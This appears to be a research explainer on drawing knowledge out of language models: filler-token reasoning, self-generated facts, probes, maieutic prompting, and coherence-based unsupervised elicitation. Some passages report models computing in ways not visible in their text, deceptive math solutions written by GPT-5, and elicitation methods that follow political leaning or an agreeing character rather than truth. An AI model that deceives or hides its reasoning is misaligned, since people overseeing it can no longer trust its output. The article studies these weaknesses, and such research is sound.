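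The team then replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original trace. The accuracy of a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. With full reasoning, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so filler produced most of the gain for a single answer. One copy of the phrase helped less than many, which means the model must have used the extra tokens for computation that doesn't appear in the text. Filler fell further behind real reasoning when the model had many attempts, and beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler worsened the results on SimpleQA-Verified.

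To test the facts themselves, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues extracted them from the traces and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt, much as in generated knowledge prompting. The facts helped considerably more than filler of similar length. A stricter filter, which removed every fact that mentioned the answer, reduced the benefit but didn't eliminate it.

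For example, without reasoning, the model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. It correctly answered Birendra after a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king after filler. Filler alone corrected its answer to another question, about the year an inventor entered a hall of fame.

So both the facts and the extra computation help. In 2021, Liu and colleagues compared knowledge statements with random sentences, but T5 had not been trained to use extra text for hidden computation. The Gemini results therefore don't imply that filler would have helped T5 or GPT-3 in the same way.

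### False facts in the reasoning

The facts a model writes for itself can be false. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in the traces. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference may come from the questions, because a hard question makes both false facts and wrong answers more likely. The team therefore compared traces for the same question, plotting accuracy after false facts against accuracy after correct ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. The gap within questions is much smaller, and may be even smaller than the slopes suggest, because some questions had as few as ten traces of each kind and random error in such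 small samples also flattens a fitted line.

In a simulation that used web search to identify false facts, keeping only traces whose facts were all correct raised the model's accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The model could not do this filtering from its own knowledge.

### Better recall without better explanations

Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, also found that reasoning helps models recall facts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly with an empty reasoning trace and 60.1% with its usual reasoning. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised this only to 61.2%.

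They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to other TriviaQA questions, and it reached 70.0%. It also improved from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a benchmark it had not trained on, so it had probably become better at using what it knew and had not just learned new facts from TriviaQA.

But the trained model's reasoning did not look consistently better. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered several wrong names and chose one of them. The trained model named Rudyard Kipling without first stating any related fact. So training can improve recall without making a model write more useful knowledge statements.

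### How much knowledge stays hidden

These experiments show that models can recall more than they do when asked plainly, but they don't measure how much more. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for knowledge in a model's internal activity. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers from each model for each of about 1,700 questions. They then used a separate set of questions to train a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right.

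They paired each right answer to a question with each wrong one, and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. One question, which asked what company makes the Volvo B58 bus, had two right answers and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put three pairs in the right order, while ranking them by the probe's scores put all eight in the right order. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

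For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. A method that relies on sampled statements may never draw out such knowledge. However, the researchers had to supply the right answer for the probe to rank, and recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it. Multiple-choice benchmarks such as CommonsenseQA also supply the right answer, so such hidden knowledge may matter less there.

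Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, relied only on models' written output. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the article text leading up to each fact. If a model could usually supply the fact from this context, they counted the fact as encoded, or stored in the model. This is close to the test for unused knowledge that elicitation requires, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. To count as knowing the fact, a model also had to answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction.

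GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without reasoning and 11–12% with it. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helped models find stored facts rather than work out new ones.

The definitions make the gap look larger, because a model counted as having encoded a fact if it met either of two criteria, but counted as knowing it only if it passed all four questions. The text before a fact may also contain clues that make the fact easier to guess. Wikipedia states its facts outright, whereas people seldom write down common sense, so models may have stored a smaller share of the knowledge that Choi's methods were meant to bring out.

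## Maieutic prompting, 2022: testing explanations for contradictions

Generated knowledge prompting doesn't check whether its knowledge statements are true, so a false one can mislead the answering model. Maieutic prompting looks for contradictions among a model's explanations and uses them to decide which explanations to accept. Jung and colleagues developed it after reading GPT-3's explanations for 100 questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0 and finding many of the explanations inconsistent. For example, GPT-3 labelled both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero" as true. It also wrote that smoke is a result of fire, then labelled the claim that smoke is not the source of fire as false.

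In her Stanford CS25 lecture, Choi described how GPT-3 rejected the claim that butterflies fly with three wings, explaining that they have four. When the researchers then asked it to judge the claim "Butterflies have 4 wings", it rejected that too. *Maeutic Prompting*, a set of slides by co-author Welleck (2022), includes GPT-3's reason, which was that butterflies have two wings on each side of their body.

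"Maieutic" comes from the Greek for midwifery. Socrates used the comparison to describe how he drew out ideas through questions. He found the contradictions in what someone believed and discarded the ideas that led to them. Choi pointed out that Socrates had developed this method for flawed human reasoning.

Two rival methods also make a model write explanations. In chain of thought prompting, the model writes reasoning steps before its answer. Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer. Voting can cancel out random mistakes, but it doesn't test whether any explanation is credible.

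### Building the tree

Maieutic prompting judges whether statements are true or false. GPT-3 is given six solved examples, then prompted to explain both possible answers. For "War cannot have a tie?", one prompt ends with "True, because" and another with "False, because". GPT-3 completed the first by saying that wars always have a victor and a loser, and the second by saying that many wars ended without a declared victor. Such explanations are called abductive because they are written for an answer supplied in the prompt. Jung and colleagues expected that supplying the answer would produce more specific explanations, including some that GPT-3 would not have generated if the prompt had left the answer open.

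GPT-3 then labels each explanation and its negation as true or false in separate prompts. An explanation is logically integral if the two labels differ. GPT-3 labelled both "Wars always have a victor and a loser" and "Wars do not always have a victor and a loser" as true, so this explanation failed. The explanation about wars without a declared victor passed.

The method stops at explanations that pass. It treats each one that fails as a new statement and prompts GPT-3 to explain why it might be true and why it might be false. This produces a maieutic tree of explanations and explanations of those explanations. The paper's main text and Welleck's slides both give this rule, but the pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses it.

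One reason GPT-3 gave against "Wars always have a victor and a loser" was that the loser is not always clear, and this explanation passed the test. At the end, the program prunes every branch that doesn't lead to a logically integral statement. In the main experiments, GPT-3 wrote three explanations for each answer at the first level and one for each answer at the second, so a tree had at most 6 + 12 = 18 explanations.

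### From weights to an answer

The tree can still contain contradictions, so the method gives each statement and each link a weight. The weight of a statement *E* at the end of a branch is its belief:

$$w_E=\frac{p(T\mid E,C)-p(T\mid \neg E,C)}{p(T\mid E,C)+p(T\mid \neg E,C)}$$

Here *p*(*T* | *E*, *C*) is the probability the model assigns to "True" for *E*, ¬*E* is the negation of *E*, and *C* is the set of solved examples. If "True" has a probability of 0.95 for *E* and 0.05 for its negation, the belief is 0.9. If the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, the belief is 0.3.

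The weight of a link is its consistency, which measures how strongly an explanation *E* of a statement *Q* belongs to the answer *A* that prompted it:

$$w_{E,Q,A}=\frac{p(E\mid Q,A,C)}{p(E\mid Q,A,C)+p(E\mid Q,\neg A,C)}$$

An explanation that is four times as probable after "False, because" as after "True, because" gets a consistency of 0.8.

The last step is to solve a weighted MAX-SAT problem, which means assigning true or false to every statement so that the constraints that hold have the greatest total weight. Jung and colleagues give the example *Q*, "Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars". GPT-3's explanation for "False", *E*_F, was that Kirk is a character in Star Trek. Suppose its explanation for "True", *E*_T, was that Kirk fought alongside Luke Skywalker. *E*_T and all the weights below are invented.

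- *E*_F is true: 0.9
- *E*_T is true: 0.3
- *E*_F implies that *Q* is false: 0.8
- *E*_T implies that *Q* is true: 0.6

An implication also holds whenever its "if" part is false. The table shows the two best assignments for each answer.

| *Q* | *E*_F | *E*_T | Weights of the constraints that hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 | 2.3 |
| False | True | True | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.8 | 2.0 |
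| True | True | True | 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 | 1.8 |
| True | False | True | 0.3 + 0.8 + 0.6 | 1.7 |

The answer is "False". The best assignment also marks *E*_T as false, although the model weakly favored it. Rejecting *E*_T loses a weight of 0.3, while accepting it would break a link with a weight of 0.6.

In the main experiments, a second model called the verifier replaced the consistency formula. It was a version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned to recognize whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It can compare any two statements in the tree, while the formula only compares an explanation with the statement it explains. Each relation the verifier finds gets a weight of 1, the highest a belief can have.

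### Results with GPT-3

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three true/false benchmarks, CommonsenseQA 2.0, CREAK and Com2Sense. CREAK combines common sense with facts about particular people and things, as in "Harry Potter can teach how to fly on a broomstick?" Com2Sense consists of pairs of similar statements with opposite answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on development questions and on CREAK's contrast set, which also pairs similar statements with opposite answers. All the prompting methods used GPT-3 both to generate text and to answer the questions.

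| Method | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | CREAK | CREAK contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard few-shot prompt | 54.1 | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| Chain of thought | 59.6 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Self-consistency | 60.8 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Generated knowledge prompting | 59.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| Maieutic prompting | 69.5 | 85.2 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuned T5 (11 billion parameters) | 68.5 | 89.5 | 75.2 |

Maieutic prompting scored 72.5% on Com2Sense, compared with 61.6% for chain of thought and 61.4% for self-consistency. Jung and colleagues chose the settings for all the methods by accuracy on the development questions, which can inflate scores, but maieutic prompting did about as well on the test questions, scoring 75.0% on Com2Sense, 68.3% on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 85.3% on CREAK.

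The paper's abstract reports "up to 20% better accuracy" than the best prompting methods. In the paper's table, maieutic prompting beat the strongest rival by 8.7 points on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 9.8 on CREAK. It led by about 20 points only against weaker methods, such as chain of thought on CREAK. Self-consistency and generated knowledge prompting each used 20 explanations per question, slightly more than the largest maieutic tree, so the lead didn't come from more explanations. Maieutic prompting does need extra queries to judge each explanation and its negation.

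Generated knowledge prompting raised GPT-3's accuracy on CREAK by 15.1 points. As on NumerSense, the model improved with statements it had generated itself.

Paired statements test whether a method still answers correctly when a small change reverses the answer, as between "Barack Obama has daughters" and "Barack Obama has no daughter". On the Com2Sense test set, maieutic prompting got 75.0% of single statements right and both statements right in 68.7% of pairs. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got only about 56% of pairs right. UnifiedQA, a fine-tuned model, got 71.3% of single statements and 51.3% of pairs right, about what independent mistakes would produce.

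Jung and colleagues write that the method's advantage grows substantially on such questions. This is true against the fine-tuned models, but on CREAK its lead over every other prompting method was slightly smaller on the contrast set than on the ordinary questions.

### What produced the gain

Adding a second level to the tree raised the score on Com2Sense from 61.3%, which was no better than chain of thought, to 72.5%. A third level made no difference. Generating more explanations per answer helped up to three, but five or ten worked no better. Jung and colleagues suggest that deeper explanations drift off topic and that additional ones repeat what the model has already written.

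Accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.4% when GPT-3 had to explain the statement without a supplied answer. The development set had only 402 questions, so the difference is about 16 questions, and the benefit of abductive explanations is uncertain.

Replacing the verifier with the consistency formula caused a larger drop, to 65.6%. The method beat the standard prompt by 14.4 points with the verifier and by 7.5 without it, so about half of the gain came from GPT-3's own knowledge and judgements, and the rest depended on a separate model's ability to spot implications and contradictions. Jung and colleagues call the method fully unsupervised. It needs no training on the benchmark, but the verifier was trained on sentence pairs that people had labelled, and the prompt contains six solved examples.

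The gain was also much smaller on StrategyQA, whose questions typically require several facts. Maieutic prompting scored 60.7%, compared with 58.2% for chain of thought and 56.3% for the standard prompt. When GPT-3 first split each question into two or three simpler ones, maieutic prompting reached 61.4% and chain of thought 57.9%. Jung and colleagues did not test multiple-choice questions, but suggested turning each choice into a statement and comparing the weights.

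### Consistent but false

The test for logical integrity can detect when a model labels a statement and its negation inconsistently, but it can't detect an error the model makes consistently. Suppose a model has learned the myth that goldfish forget everything within seconds. It may label the myth true and its negation false, so the myth would pass the test and get a high belief weight.

Six language-processing experts rated the explanations that the solver had marked true for 100 questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0. The method had answered 50 of the questions wrongly. For 58% of those, at least one explanation marked true was not factual, so the search for contradictions often failed to remove false statements.

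True explanations did not always lead to the benchmark's answer either. In 23% of the cases answered wrongly, the experts judged the accepted explanations completely helpful for reaching the correct answer. Jung and colleagues found that many of these questions had no clear-cut answer, so some of the answers marked wrong may be defensible. The percentages are rough because they come from only 50 questions.

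### Coherence across many questions

Jung and colleagues also suggested using explanations for one question as evidence about another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for consistent answers across a whole set of questions. They don't cite maieutic prompting, and their method has no explanations or trees. It searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

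$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i\mid x_i, D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)-I(D)$$

Here *y*ᵢ is the label of statement *x*ᵢ. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions between labels, and *α* sets the balance between the two. The search usually starts with eight random labels, then adds or changes one at a time, fixing contradictions as it goes. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a poor start.

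Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the models' own labels. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct labels. For judging solutions to school math problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. The same models were often no better than chance when asked zero-shot. This is strong evidence of elicitation, because no verifier supplied another model's judgements.

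Mutual prediction contributed more to this result than the check for contradictions did. Removing the check lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. But when the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the search almost always gave every item the same label without the check.

The method also failed on a task designed to be impossible. The researchers counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but didn't tell the model this rule. Accuracy was no better than chance, since the model had no reason to connect the sun with quality. Coherence can reveal distinctions that the model already makes, but not which one the researchers have in mind.

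### When coherence is evidence of truth

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They discuss Wen's method but do not cite maieutic prompting. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

$$\chi(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p(a_i\mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

Coherence is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to all the answers together. In one example, mustard is likelier than mayonnaise on burgers, at 35% to 30%, and ketchup is likelier than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But the probability of mayonnaise on both is 30%, while that of mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries is only 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair, although it is not the most probable choice for either food.

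Qiu and colleagues study the use of coherence to choose between answers that fit a set of known labels, and prove a lower bound on its worst-case accuracy. The bound is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that produced the correct answers, so the guarantee depends on what the model has already learned. They argue that a coherent set of falsehoods will usually have a low probability because it conflicts with the training data, but they leave open whether this is enough to identify the truth. The argument is weakest for errors that people often repeat in writing.

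Their experiments are preliminary. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to deliberately deceptive math solutions by GPT-5 than to honest ones. Honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems fit together. In another experiment, a model with a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 math problems in light of one another. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but the best round of each run averaged 45.9%. Some of that difference comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. Even so, Qiu and colleagues warn that optimizing too much for coherence can make results worse.

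The most coherent way to label a set of statements may also follow something other than truth. Sorting political claims by party, for example, can be just as consistent as sorting them by truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with claims that had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. They asked for accuracy, but the labels from nearly every method matched political leaning better. On math problems, most methods lost more than 10 points when the prompt included a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution.

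Canavan and colleagues neither tested nor cited maieutic prompting, and they used a substitute for Wen's method that takes less compute. They also found that the methods they tested were about as confident on political value judgements, which have no objective answer, as on math. Maieutic prompting has a similar weakness, because its solver returns true or false even when a question has no clear answer.

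### Adding rules from outside the model

Choi's group used MAX-SAT again in a system that adds rules written by people. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, describe Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgements, mostly from crowd workers in the United States. It could give badly wrong answers to unusual questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

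Delphi Hybrid, an extended version of Delphi, splits a situation into simpler parts and collects Delphi's judgements of the parts and of paraphrases. It adds judgements based on ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and builds a network linking judgements that support or contradict one another. A solver then finds the judgements that fit together best. In her Stanford CS25 lecture, Choi compared this network to a maieutic tree and said that it preserved or improved performance. Unlike a maieutic tree, it can correct a judgement that the model makes consistently, if one of the rules conflicts with that judgement.
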